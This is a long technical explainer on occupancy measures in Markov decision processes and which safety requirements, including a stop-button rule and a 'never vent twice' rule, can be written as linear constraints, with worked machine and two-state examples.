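# Which safety requirements can be written as linear constraints on occupancy measures

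## What is an occupancy measure, and what does a linear constraint on it say?

An occupancy measure is a list of numbers giving how often an agent is expected to take each action in each state of its environment. Researchers in planning and reinforcement learning (the training of agents by trial, error and reward) use it because it lets them treat a question about behaviour over time as a question about one vector. If a safety requirement amounts to a bound on a weighted sum of that vector's entries, a linear program can find the best behaviour that meets it. A linear program maximises a weighted sum of unknowns subject to linear equations and inequalities, and standard solvers handle large ones. Many safety requirements do not have this form, or take it only after someone redesigns the state.

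### The model and the measure

A Markov decision process (MDP) has states, actions, a starting distribution $\mu$, a reward $r(s,a)$ for each step, and transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$ that depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action. A stationary policy depends only on the current state, while a history-dependent policy may depend on anything that has happened so far. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one complete run.

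In this example, a machine is either normal or degraded and starts out normal. In the normal state, the operator can run it fast, which gives a reward of 2 and degrades it with probability 0.2, or run it carefully, which gives a reward of 1 and never degrades it. In the degraded state, the only action is repair, which gives a reward of 0 and always returns the machine to normal. The discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9, so each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before it.

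The discounted occupancy measure of a policy is

$$x(s,a)=\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\,\Pr(s_t=s,\;a_t=a).$$

A visit at the start counts as 1, and a visit ten steps later counts as about 0.35. The entries add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 here, so the machine has ten discounted steps to divide among fast, careful and repair.

It cannot divide them freely, because a machine that runs fast will sometimes need repair. The flow equations express this. For every state $s$,

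$$\sum_a x(s,a)=\mu(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\,x(s',a').$$

On the left are the expected visits to $s$. On the right are the expected arrivals: the chance of starting there, plus the discounted inflow from every state and action that can lead there. Write $f$, $c$ and $d$ for the discounted numbers of fast, careful and repair steps. Since repair is the only action in the degraded state, $d$ is also the number of degraded visits, and the two flow equations are

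$$f+c=1+0.9\,(0.8f+c+d),\qquad d=0.9\times 0.2f=0.18f.$$

An operator who always runs fast has $c=0$. The equations then give about 8.47 normal visits and 1.53 degraded ones, for a value of 16.95. An operator who is always careful gets ten normal visits, no degraded ones, and a value of 10.

### Getting a policy back out

A planner that works with $x$ must at some point turn it back into behaviour. The recipe is to divide each entry by the total for its state:

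$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{x(s,a)}{\sum_b x(s,b)}.$$

In a state with no visits, any choice works. The recipe also works when $x$ came from a policy that used its memory in a complicated way, though this is less obvious. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) gives a compact proof. It takes the measure of any policy and forms the stationary policy above. The original policy's state visits satisfy the flow equations. Because of how the stationary policy was built, those equations become "visits equal starts plus $\gamma$ times visits moved along by the stationary policy". With a discount below 1, that system has exactly one solution. The stationary policy's own visits also solve it, so the two measures coincide. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) states the same result for much more general state spaces.

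Giving a policy memory therefore does not enlarge the set of achievable occupancy measures, as long as the states stay the same. The argument also works for any non-negative numbers that satisfy the flow equations, even if they didn't come from a policy, so the achievable measures are exactly the non-negative solutions of those equations.

An occupancy measure does not always determine a single policy. Müller and Montúfar (2022), in *Geometry and convergence of natural policy gradient methods*, recall that stationary policies and measures correspond one to one when every policy visits every state with positive probability. Without that condition, two policies can differ in states they never reach and still have the same measure. If history-dependent policies are allowed, policies that behave very differently can have the same measure even when they visit every state, as in the machine example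 below.

All of this assumes that the agent observes the state. Müller and Montúfar note that if the agent must choose its actions from a partial observation, the set of achievable occupancy measures is no longer a polytope, and describing it requires polynomials of higher degree.

### Why the set is a polytope, and what sits at its corners

Occupancy measures have a fixed total and are defined by finitely many linear equations and inequalities, so they form a polytope, a bounded, flat-sided shape that generalizes the polygon. The polytope is convex, meaning it contains every weighted average of its members. For example, if a coin flipped once at the start decides which of two policies to follow, the occupancy measure of this mixture is the average of the two policies' measures, weighted by the probabilities of heads and tails.

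The corners of the polytope are the occupancy measures of deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves this in two steps. First, if a deterministic policy's measure is an average of two measures, both must be zero for every action the policy does not take, because non-negative numbers average to zero only if they are all zero. Their policies therefore take the same actions in every state they reach, so the two measures are equal and the original is a corner. Second, each corner is the unique best point of the polytope for some reward function. Every MDP has an optimal deterministic policy, so the corner must be that policy's measure.

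The machine's occupancy measure has three unknowns and two independent equations, so its possible values form a line segment. The always-fast policy gives one end, $(f,c,d)\approx(8.47,\,0,\,1.53)$, and the always-careful policy gives the other, $(0,10,0)$. Any policy an operator could follow, however complicated, has an occupancy measure on that segment.

### Four versions of the measure

The discounted measure is one of four in common use, and the choice among them partly determines what a constraint can express. The table gives the entry for the degraded state when a machine always runs fast.

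| Version | What an entry records | Degraded entry, always fast | What drops out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per time step | Probability of the state and action at step $t$ | 0, then 0.2, 0.16, 0.168 and so on | Nothing about timing |
| Discounted | Expected visits, later ones weighted less | 1.53 out of 10 | When the visits happen; most of the far future |
| Total visits | Expected visits, all weighted equally | Infinite, since the machine never retires | When the visits happen |
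| Long-run frequency | Share of time in the limit | 0.167 | Anything that happens only finitely often |

The per-time-step version suits tasks with a fixed number of steps. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020) uses one variable for each state, action and step, with flow equations linking each step to the one before. A hundred steps therefore require a hundred times as many variables. However, this version allows constraints on a particular step, such as "at step 3 the machine is degraded with probability at most 0.1", which none of the other versions can express unless the state includes a clock. The resulting policy may also depend on the step.

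Total visits make sense when every run ends, meaning that the process enters an absorbing state (one it never leaves) and stops accumulating reward or cost. *Absorbing Markov Decision Processes* (Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau, 2025) treats this case and mentions the usual assumption that the expected time to absorption is finite under every policy. *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with a cemetery* (Piunovskiy and Zhang, 2023) allows policies with infinite measures and shows that the corners that are finite measures still come from deterministic stationary policies. The discounted version is a special case. If the machine had a 10% chance of being scrapped after every step, its expected total number of degraded visits under the always-fast policy would be the same 1.53.

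Long-run frequencies suit systems that run indefinitely. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints* (Singh, Gupta and Shroff, 2020) is motivated by a battery-powered wireless transmitter that should use as little power as possible while keeping its average queue below a limit. A thousand overloaded steps at the start would not change that average. The paper's linear program also needs a condition that the discounted one does not, which is that every stationary policy must lead to a single recurrent group of states from any starting point. Otherwise, long-run behaviour depends on which group the process ends up in, and dividing the frequencies to recover a policy can give the wrong one.

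None of the four versions records which visits belong to the same trajectory. The per-time-step version gives the probability that the machine is degraded at step 1 and the probability that it is degraded at step 3, but not the probability that it is degraded at both steps in the same run.

### A linear constraint is a bound on an expected sum

Choose any weight $w(s,a)$ for each state and action, and any bound $b$, and require $\sum_{s,a}w(s,a)\,x(s,a)\le b$. Treat the weight as a cost the agent pays whenever it takes action $a$ in state $s$. The expected cost at step $t$ is the sum, over all pairs, of the cost times the probability of that pair at that step. Multiplying by $\gamma^t$, adding over all steps and collecting the terms for each pair gives

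$$\sum_{s,a}w(s,a)\,x(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\,w(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The identity follows from the linearity of expectation alone, and Efroni and colleagues prove their undiscounted version in three lines. It holds for every choice of weights, so a constraint is linear in the occupancy measure exactly when it bounds the expected sum of some per-step cost. Weights may be negative, so a lower bound can be written as an upper bound on the negated cost, and an equation as a lower and an upper bound together.

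The other versions work the same way, but replace the discounted sum with a sum up to a deadline, a sum until absorption or a long-run average. *Convex Analytic Methods in Markov Decision Processes*, by Borkar, lists seven cost criteria and excludes only one from this treatment, a risk-sensitive criterion that multiplies the costs of successive steps instead of adding them.

An MDP in which an agent maximises reward subject to bounds of this kind is a constrained MDP. Its linear program is

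$$\max_{x\ge0}\ \sum_{s,a}r(s,a)\,x(s,a)\quad\text{subject to the flow equations and}\quad\sum_{s,a}w_k(s,a)\,x(s,a)\le b_k\ \text{ for each } k.$$

Solving the linear program and dividing each entry of the solution by its state's total gives an optimal stationary policy. History-dependent policies can't do better, because their occupancy measures also lie in the polytope.

*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* covers two seemingly minor changes that make it NP-hard to check whether any policy meets the constraints, which means that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. The first is to require a deterministic policy. The proof turns a graph into an MDP and uses two linear constraints to force the agent to return to its starting vertex after exactly as many steps as there are vertices. A deterministic policy can do that only by visiting every vertex once, and finding such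 a tour is a classic NP-hard problem. The second change is to give each cost its own discount factor. Each constraint is then linear in a different occupancy measure, and Eugene Feinberg showed in 2000 that this case is NP-hard too. Because a constraint is linear in a particular occupancy measure, whoever writes the constraints should choose that measure first.

### Where the method comes from, and a current use

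*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an AI alignment paper that uses the long-run polytope, traces the linear program for MDPs, which predates the constrained version, to Alan Manne's work of 1960. In 1972 Cyrus Derman and Arthur Veinott, in *Constrained Markov Decision Chains*, gave an algorithm for minimising long-run average cost under linear constraints on the state-action frequencies. Eitan Altman extended the discounted theory to countably many states in *Denumerable Constrained Markov Decision Processes and Finite Approximations* (1994), and his 1999 book on constrained MDPs became the standard reference. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) credits that book with the linear program but reports that PPO-Lagrangian is the dominant method in practice. PPO-Lagrangian trains a policy on reward minus a penalty and adjusts the penalty during training.

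*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) works with the polytope more directly. Its agent must learn to balance several objectives in an unknown environment without ever running an unsafe policy. Linear constraints on the per-time-step measure define the safe set. A constraint may cover a single step or the whole episode, and the mathematics is the same for both. The agent starts from a policy known to satisfy every constraint with a margin, and it overestimates costs until the data justify lower estimates. As a result, with high probability, every policy it executes during learning is in the safe set.

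This guarantee is described as "zero constraint violation", meaning that the policy's *expected* cost is within the threshold. An individual episode can still exceed the threshold without counting as a violation.

### The machine under a cap

Suppose the machine's owner will tolerate at most 0.5 discounted visits to the degraded state. The cost function is 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere, so the constraint is $d\le0.5$. The always-fast policy violates it, with $d=1.53$.

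Since $d=0.18f$, the cap allows at most $0.5/0.18\approx2.78$ fast steps. There are $10-0.5=9.5$ visits to the normal state, which leaves 6.72 careful steps. The value is $2\times2.78+6.72=12.28$, compared with 10 for always careful and 16.95 for always fast. In the normal state, the policy runs fast about 29% of the time ($2.78/9.5$).

The cap cuts the segment of achievable measures partway along. The best permitted point is at the cut rather than at an endpoint of the original segment, so the optimal policy has to randomise. Along the segment the value is $10+4.56d$, so each extra unit of allowed degradation adds 4.56, which is the constraint's shadow price. Under a penalty of exactly 4.56 per degraded visit, every policy would be equally good, so no fixed penalty can replace the cap.

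Other policies reach the same point as the 29% policy. Piunovskiy and Zhang show, for total costs and under mild conditions, that a problem with $J$ constraints has a solution mixing at most $J+1$ deterministic stationary policies. With one cap on the machine, two policies are enough. A single random choice at the start sets the machine to run fast forever with probability 0.33 and carefully forever otherwise. In a fleet of a hundred machines, about 33 would average 1.53 degraded visits each, three times the cap, and the other 67 would never degrade. This fleet has the same occupancy measure, value and average number of degraded visits as one in which every machine follows the 29% policy, so the constraint does not capture the requirement of an owner who cares about the difference.

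A constraint can also be wrong because the measure and the bound are scaled differently. Many authors multiply the measure by $1-\gamma$ so that it sums to 1, and the bound must then be multiplied by the same factor, which takes it from 0.5 to 0.05 in the machine example. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) includes the factor in the measure but compares the result with limits defined for sums without it. Taken literally, that program would let the machine run fast all the time, because the rescaled degraded entry is 0.153, which is below the original bound of 0.5. The lecture notes *Linear programming formulation* leave the factor out, as the machine example does.

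### Capping how likely an action is

Some requirements concern how the agent chooses and not how much damage accumulates: "in the normal state, run fast with probability at most 10%". In terms of the measure this probability is a ratio, $f/(f+c)$, and ratios are not linear. But the denominator is never negative, so both sides can be multiplied by it:

$$f\le0.1\,(f+c),\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad 0.9f-0.1c\le0.$$

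This is a linear constraint. Its per-step cost is 0.9 for a fast step and −0.1 for a careful one, with a budget of zero. Together with the flow equations, it gives 0.98 fast steps, 8.84 careful ones and 0.18 degraded visits, for a value of about 10.81. In general, a cap $p$ on the probability of action $a$ in state $s$ is written $x(s,a)-p\sum_b x(s,b)\le0$. Minimum probabilities can be written the same way, and so can a rule that one action be no more likely than another in the same state.

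The cap holds at every visit only if the agent follows the recovered stationary policy. A policy that decides at random, once at the start, whether to run fast forever, with a 12% chance of doing so, has the same measure and so satisfies the same inequality, yet it breaks the rule at every normal step in 12% of runs. The multiplication also works only when there is a single denominator. A rule that the agent be equally likely to take some action in two different states has two denominators, and clearing them leaves products of unknowns, so the constraint is not linear.

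## How can one tell whether a requirement can be written as linear constraints?

A safety requirement divides policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones. It is linear if there are finitely many weight vectors $w_1,\dots,w_K$ and bounds $b_1,\dots,b_K$ such that, for every policy $\pi$ with occupancy measure $x^\pi$,

$$\pi\text{ is acceptable}\iff\sum_{s,a}w_k(s,a)\,x^\pi(s,a)\le b_k\ \text{ for every }k.$$

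Finding such weights proves that a requirement is linear, but a requirement may be linear even if we fail to find them. Three tests on the set of acceptable policies determine whether it is. The tests apply to one MDP and one version of the measure at a time (below, the discounted version), so a requirement that fails may still pass if the state is expanded to record more of the past.

### The same-measure, mixture and flat-face tests

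Under the same-measure test, two policies with the same occupancy measure must either both satisfy the requirement or both violate it, because linear constraints depend on a policy only through $x^\pi$. If a fleet owner cares whether a third of the machines take all the wear or every machine shares it, the requirement fails the test, and no choice of weights can express it.

A requirement passes the mixture test if every mixture of two acceptable policies is also acceptable. Any requirement written as linear constraints passes, because the measure of a mixture is the weighted average of the two policies' measures, so if both policies keep a linear function of the measure at most $b$, their mixture does too. Suppose the machine's owner wants either at most 0.1 degraded visits or at least 1.4, because a permanent repair crew pays for itself only if it is busy. Always careful (0 visits) and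 always fast (1.53) are both acceptable, but their even mixture (0.76) is not. This one failure is enough to show that no set of linear constraints, however large, can express the owner's requirement.

Averaging the two policies' action probabilities does not reproduce their even mixture. A policy that runs fast half the time in the normal state has 0.83 degraded visits, more than the even mixture has. The stationary policy that matches the even mixture runs fast only 46% of the time, because the careful policy contributes more of the normal visits. For someone who considers only stationary policies, the mixture test applies to that matching policy.

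Under the flat-face test, the occupancy measures of acceptable policies must form a closed set with finitely many flat faces. A face is the part of a set that a flat sheet touches when pressed against it from outside, such as a corner, an edge or a side. Each linear constraint cuts the polytope along a plane, so finitely many constraints leave finitely many faces. Every point of the polytope is the measure of some policy, so the acceptable measures fill everything that remains after the cuts.

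A rule that visit counts must stay within a small distance of a reference policy's counts passes the other two tests but usually fails this one. The measures that satisfy it form a ball, which is the intersection of infinitely many linear constraints, one for each tangent plane. A finite number of tangents can only approximate the ball. In two dimensions, eight evenly spaced tangents allow points up to 8% farther from the centre than the rule does, and 32 reduce the maximum excess to 0.5%.

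The word "closed" excludes strict inequalities. Requiring "fewer than 0.5 degraded visits" instead of "at most 0.5" removes only one point from the machine's segment, but then there is no best policy, because policies can get arbitrarily close to a value of 12.28 without reaching it.

### Why passing all three is enough

Suppose a requirement passes all three tests, and let $X$ be the set of measures of its acceptable policies.

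If a policy's measure is in $X$, some acceptable policy has the same measure, so by the same-measure test the first policy is acceptable too. A policy is therefore acceptable exactly when its measure is in $X$, so $X$ fully describes the requirement.

$X$ is convex by the mixture test. Any two points of $X$ are the measures of two acceptable policies. Every weighted average of those points is the measure of a mixture of the two policies, and that mixture is also acceptable.

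$X$ passes the flat-face test, so it is closed and has finitely many faces, and therefore finitely many corners. It is also bounded, because it lies inside the polytope of achievable measures. Since $X$ is closed, bounded and convex, it consists of all the weighted averages of its corners. By the Minkowski–Weyl theorem, the set of weighted averages of finitely many points is the solution set of a finite list of linear inequalities. Each inequality bounds an expected sum of per-step costs, so these inequalities are the required constraints.

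The machine's achievable measures form a segment, and the closed convex parts of a segment are shorter segments and single points. So the linear requirements that at least one policy can meet are exactly those that keep the number of degraded visits between two bounds.

If a requirement depends only on a few expected totals, such as energy used and damage done, the designer can test it using those totals, even in larger problems whose polytopes nobody can picture. *Fault-Tolerant Design and Multi-Objective Model Checking for Real-Time Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2026) notes that the achievable vectors of several total rewards also form a bounded polytope with finitely many faces. With two totals, the designer can draw the acceptable region and check whether it is convex, closed and straight-edged.

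### When constraints can separate good policies from bad ones

Designers have often judged only a few examples of behaviour as good or bad. In *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, Miura (2023) examines when linear constraints can separate a finite list of good stationary policies from a finite list of bad ones. The constraints are lower bounds on several expected discounted rewards.

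Linear constraints can admit every good policy and exclude every bad one exactly when no bad policy's occupancy measure is a weighted average of the good policies' measures. The set of all such averages is called the convex hull. Separating the good policies from the bad ones takes at most one constraint per bad policy.

The "only if" half follows from the mixture test, because any linear constraints that admit the good policies also admit their whole hull. Miura takes the "if" half from a known result on separating sets of points. Let $\rho$ be the measure of a bad policy outside the hull, let $y$ be the point of the hull nearest to $\rho$, and let $w=\rho-y$ be the weights. Every point $x$ of the hull satisfies $w\cdot x\le w\cdot y$, while $w\cdot\rho$ is larger than $w\cdot y$. The constraint with weights $w$ and bound $w\cdot y$ therefore admits all the good policies and excludes this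 bad one. Repeating this for each bad policy gives the full set of constraints.

A single constraint is enough only under the stronger condition that the hull of the good policies and the hull of the bad ones do not intersect.

Miura leaves an algorithm for checking these conditions to later work. One can test whether a bad policy's occupancy measure lies in the hull by solving a small linear program for non-negative weights that add up to 1 and make the weighted average of the good measures equal the bad one. Finding the smallest number of constraints is a separate problem.

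### The "exactly one of the two" task

Miura's worked example is a task from *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021). The task has two states, left and right, and two actions, $a$ and $b$. The good policies are the two that use each action in exactly one state, and the bad ones are "always $a$" and "always $b$".

Suppose the agent starts in the left state, either action takes it to the other state, and the discount factor is 0.9. It then makes 5.26 discounted visits to the left state and 4.74 to the right. The table gives the discounted number of times each policy uses $b$.

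| Policy | $b$ on the left | $b$ on the right | Total | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always $a$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | Bad |
| $b$ on the right only | 0 | 4.74 | 4.74 | Good |
| $b$ on the left only | 5.26 | 0 | 5.26 | Good |
| Always $b$ | 5.26 | 4.74 | 10 | Bad |

Miura uses two reward functions. Both give 0 for $a$, while $b$ earns 1 under the first and −1 under the second. The lower bounds on total reward are 2 and −8 respectively, so the total under the first function must be between 2 and 8. Both good policies have totals in that range, and neither bad policy does.

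Neither bound can do this alone. Plotting the two middle columns against each other puts the four policies at the corners of a rectangle, with the good ones on one diagonal and the bad ones on the other. The diagonals cross, so the convex hulls of the two lists share a point and no single linear constraint separates the lists.

The same approach works for any lists of good and bad deterministic policies, provided that no good policy has the same measure as a bad one. The measure of a deterministic policy is a corner of the polytope, and a corner is never a weighted average of other points. So a bad policy's measure can lie in the convex hull of the good policies' measures only if it equals one of them. The good policies may also be randomised, since the argument only requires the bad ones to be deterministic.

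Linear constraints cannot always separate good policies from bad ones if a bad policy randomises. Suppose the machine's owner lists "always fast" and "always careful" as good and the 29% policy as bad. The occupancy measure of the 29% policy lies on the segment between those of the other two, so any linear constraints that allow both good policies also allow the bad one.

### What the separating constraints also admit

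A pair of lists specifies only part of a requirement, and the constraints determine the rest. In the two-state task, a policy that chooses $b$ with the same probability in both states satisfies the bounds of 2 and 8 whenever that probability is between 20% and 80%. A policy that chooses $a$ with probability 80% in both states is therefore acceptable, although it is much closer to "always $a$" than to either good policy.

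Tightening the constraints helps only up to a point, because the smallest region that contains both good policies and can be defined by linear constraints is the diagonal between them. For stationary policies, this diagonal requires the probabilities of $b$ on the left and on the right to add up to 1. Its midpoint is the even mixture of the two good policies and also of the two bad ones, because the diagonals cross there. An agent that flips a coin at the start and follows "always $a$" or "always $b$" from then on has the same occupancy measure as that midpoint. Any linear constraints that allow both good policies therefore allow this agent, even though every one of its runs follows a bad policy.

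If every unlisted policy counts as unacceptable, "exactly one of the two" fails the mixture test. This doesn't contradict Miura's result, which concerns lists that omit mixtures. A designer who works from examples should therefore also check some mixtures of the good policies and list any bad ones before choosing the constraints. Listing a bad mixture makes the hull condition fail, which shows that the requirement can't be written as linear constraints.

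The constraints also depend on the environment used to calculate the totals. With a discount factor of 0.5, the four totals in the table become 0, 0.67, 1.33 and 2, so the old bounds of 2 and 8 would exclude both good policies and admit "always $b$".

### Why a single reward can do less

Abel and colleagues studied rewards rather than constraints. They asked whether a designer can always convey a task through a reward that depends only on the current step. In one of their definitions, a task is a set of acceptable deterministic policies, and a reward expresses the task if every acceptable policy is optimal and no other deterministic policy is. "Exactly one of the two" cannot be expressed this way. If both acceptable policies are optimal, then both actions are optimal in both states, so "always $a$" and "always $b$" are optimal too. They add that changing the transitions or the discount factor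 doesn't make the task expressible.

The more familiar grid task "always move in the same direction" has the same problem. Four policies are acceptable, but no reward on positions and moves ranks all four above every other policy.

They also consider a looser standard, under which acceptable policies may differ in value as long as each has a higher value than every unacceptable one. This corresponds to a single linear constraint whose bound lies between the lowest acceptable value and the highest unacceptable value. The looser standard can express more tasks. For example, if only "always $b$" is bad, capping discounted uses of $b$ at 6 excludes it and allows the other three policies, whereas no reward makes those three optimal without also making "always $b$" optimal. The looser standard still cannot express "exactly one of the two". The two good measures in the table add up to the same vector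 as the two bad ones, so for any reward the good values and the bad values have the same sum, and the good values cannot both be higher than both bad values.

Such failures also occur in randomly sampled cases. Abel and colleagues sampled 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly all settings, no reward could express some of the sets, and the share that could be expressed fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. An environment with four states and three actions has 81 deterministic policies. By Miura's result, separating any of those sets from the remaining policies would take at most 80 linear constraints, as long as no acceptable policy has the same occupancy measure as an unacceptable one.

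For a single reward, Abel and colleagues give an efficient test. A policy's value is linear in the reward, so a linear program can solve for the rewards. It maximizes a margin $\epsilon$, subject to all good policies having equal value and every neighbour, meaning a bad policy that differs from a good one in a single action, being worse by at least $\epsilon$. If the largest $\epsilon$ is positive, the solution is a suitable reward; otherwise none exists. Checking only these neighbours is enough because any non-optimal policy can be improved one action at a time until it is optimal, and a path from a bad policy to a good one must pass through a neighbour.

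Researchers disagree about how much these failures matter. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) object to defining a goal as a set of behaviours, since the agent then has little left to work out. They start from preferences over histories, stated before anyone chooses an environment, and give five axioms under which those preferences reduce to a single per-step reward, with a discount that may depend on the step. One axiom is independence: if $A$ is better than $B$, then a gamble between $A$ and $C$ is better than the same gamble between $B$ and $C$.

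Whether tasks like "exactly one of the two" violate independence, as Miura suggests, depends on whether the preferences are over measures or over histories. Independence implies that the even mixture of the good policies is better than the even mixture of the bad ones. The two mixtures have the same measure, so a preference over measures cannot satisfy independence, but a preference over histories can. In this environment the good policies are those whose runs alternate between $a$ and $b$, and preferring alternating runs is consistent with independence. It violates a different axiom, added by Bowling and colleagues, that putting the same step in front of two histories may only rescale how much better one is than the other. The one-step histories "$a$" and "$b$" are equally good, but when $a$ is put in front of both, only the second alternates. The preference is still coherent, and the reward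 fails because it doesn't depend on the previous action.

### What a measure determines about individual runs

In *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compare 17 ways of stating an objective, including ordinary rewards, several rewards at once, temporal logic and arbitrary functions of the occupancy measure. For every pair, they prove whether each can produce every ranking of stationary policies that the other can. They suspect that none of the most expressive options is practical to optimise in general.

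Their comparison includes a way to express "exactly one of the two" by taking the absolute value of an expected reward. With a random starting state and a discount factor of 0.9, the good policies score 10 and the bad ones 0. But an even mixture of the two good policies scores 0, so requiring a score of at least 5 fails the mixture test, and a linear program cannot enforce that requirement.

Bounds can express some requirements that expected scores cannot. Suppose an agent chooses once between $A$ and $B$. It should choose $A$ at least half the time, and all probabilities from 0.5 up are equally good. This requirement is the linear constraint $x(\text{start},A)\ge0.5$, but no way of scoring whole trajectories and ranking policies by expected score can express it. Always choosing $A$ must rank above always choosing $B$, so $A$ needs the higher score. But then always choosing $A$ also ranks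 above choosing it half the time, when the two should rank equally.

One of their lemmas, which bears directly on the same-measure test, states that two stationary policies have the same occupancy measure exactly when they produce the same probability distribution over trajectories. Policies with the same trajectory distribution have the same measure because the measure is calculated by counting visits along trajectories. For the converse, dividing each entry of the measure by its state's total gives the policy's action probabilities in every state it visits. The probability of any initial stretch of a trajectory is the product of its starting probability and the action and transition probabilities along the way. The measure determines the action probabilities, and the environment determines the rest, so two policies with the same measure assign every initial stretch the same probability.

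Among stationary policies, any requirement about what happens during runs therefore passes the same-measure test. Only the shape of the acceptable set can make such a requirement non-linear.

The proof fails for history-dependent policies. Dividing the entries still gives a probability for each action, but this is an average over visits, and the policy may act differently at each visit depending on what came before. In the two-state task, the even mixture of the good policies has the same occupancy measure as the even mixture of the bad ones, even though the first alternates in every run and the second never does. Subramani and colleagues note that a reward machine (a reward function with finite memory) can distinguish history-dependent policies that no function of the occupancy measure can.

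The rule "always alternate" therefore fails whether or not the agent has memory. If only stationary policies are allowed, it fails the mixture test, because the policy that matches the even mixture of the acceptable policies flips a coin at every step and so doesn't alternate reliably. If policies may use memory, it fails the same-measure test, because the mixture is acceptable but has the same measure as an unacceptable policy.

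### A stop button that nobody presses

Even for stationary policies, the occupancy measure doesn't show what the agent would do in states it never visits. For example, an agent might have a stop button that, in the model, has zero probability of being pressed. One policy would stop if the button were pressed, and another would carry on working. If the two policies act the same in every other state, their measures are identical, with zeros in every entry for the "pressed" state. The requirement "stop when the button is pressed" therefore fails the same-measure test, because only the first policy satisfies it.

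No choice of weights helps, because each weight on the "pressed" state is multiplied by that state's occupancy, which is zero. If a cap on the probability of ignoring the button is rewritten without the ratio, it becomes $0\le0$, so it doesn't favor policies that would stop over policies that wouldn't.

Abel and colleagues describe a task that no reward can express, because its one acceptable policy differs from an unacceptable one only in an unreachable state. Miura's condition that good and bad policies have different occupancy measures excludes such tasks. Most of the more expressive objectives have the same limitation. Of the 17 kinds of objective that Subramani and colleagues compare, only the two that score or rank policies directly can distinguish policies that differ only in unvisited states.

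Bowling and colleagues treat a goal that depends on outcomes the agent can never experience as a sign of a mistake in the definition of a goal. That seems right for many goals, but it is less convincing for a stop button. A press has probability zero because the modeller assumes that nobody will press the button, and the requirement exists for the case in which someone does.

The remedy is to change the model so that presses sometimes happen. Suppose the button is pressed with probability 0.001 at every step after the first, and the discount factor is 0.9. An agent that ignores every press then accumulates $0.001\times9=0.009$ discounted ignored presses. The two policies now have different measures, but the bound needs care: a limit of 0.01 on ignored presses, which looks strict, would admit an agent that never stops. A cap on the share of presses it ignores avoids this:

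$$x(\text{pressed},\text{ignore})\le0.01\,\big(x(\text{pressed},\text{ignore})+x(\text{pressed},\text{stop})\big).$$

For the agent that ignores every press, the left side is 0.009 and the right side is 0.00009, so the constraint excludes this agent whenever the probability of a press is above zero.

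## What if the requirement depends on what happened earlier?

Suppose a controller can vent a pollutant or hold it at each of two steps, and the state does not record past venting. One policy flips a coin at the start and then vents at both steps or at neither. Another flips a new coin at each step to decide whether to vent. A third picks one of the two steps at random and vents only then. Each policy vents with probability 0.5 at each step, so all three have the same occupancy measure, even in the per-time-step version, which keeps the most information. But their probabilities of venting twice are 0.5, 0.25 and 0, respectively.

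"Never vent twice" therefore fails the same-measure test. Any constraint on this measure that allows the third policy, which always obeys the rule, also allows the first, which breaks it in half of its runs. A designer could guarantee the rule is obeyed by banning venting at step 2, but that would also exclude the third policy.

### Adding a flag

The remedy is to add memory to the state. A flag $m$ starts at 0 and switches to 1 once the controller has vented. Step 2 now has two states, so the measure has four entries there instead of two.

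| Policy | $m=0$, vent | $m=0$, hold | $m=1$, vent | $m=1$, hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One coin at the start | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A fresh coin each step | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| One random step | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

In every row the two "vent" entries add up to 0.5, and that sum is all the old measure recorded. The entry for venting with the flag up is the probability of venting twice, so the rule becomes

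$$x_2(m{=}1,\text{vent})\le0.$$

This is a linear constraint with weight 1 on a single entry. Replacing the 0 with 0.1 would allow a double vent in at most 10% of runs.

In longer runs, a flag that records whether a vent has happened is enough to forbid a second vent, but not to limit the probability of one. If every vent with the flag up has a cost of 1, a run with five vents has a total cost of 4, so the constraint bounds the expected number of repeat vents, not the probability of having any. Bounding that probability requires a third memory value, "has already vented twice", after which further vents add no cost. Each run then has a total cost of 0 or 1, and the expected cost is the probability of breaking the rule.

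The same method works for runs that never end. Cordiano, He and De Schutter (2026), in *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints*, require a system to stay in a safe region forever with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. They store one bit that records whether the system has been safe at every step so far, and another that equals 1 only at the first violation. The second bit sums to 1 over a run if the system ever leaves the region and to 0 otherwise, so its expected sum is the probability of ever leaving. That sum must be undiscounted, but their objective is discounted, so they also store the current discount weight $\gamma^t$. Both sums can then be written with one undiscounted measure, but the memory can take infinitely many values.

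Earlier work often avoided the extra memory by limiting the sum of the probabilities of breaking a rule at each step. By Boole's inequality, the probability of ever breaking the rule is at most this sum, but limiting the sum can be very cautious. In the venting example, the sum is 1 for all three policies, while the probability of venting at all is 0.5, 0.75 and 1. If an owner allowed venting in at most 60% of runs, the first policy would comply, but a constraint on the sum would reject it.

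### Why remembering everything makes any such bound linear

Suppose runs last $T$ steps and the state is the entire history so far. Let $F$ be any function that assigns a number to each complete run, such as the damage done, or 1 if the run breaks a rule and 0 if it doesn't. Charge nothing until the last step and then charge $F$. At that step the history $h$ and the final action $a$ together make up the complete run, so the entry $x_T(h,a)$ is the probability of that run, and

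$$\mathbb{E}[F]=\sum_{h,a}F(h,a)\,x_T(h,a).$$

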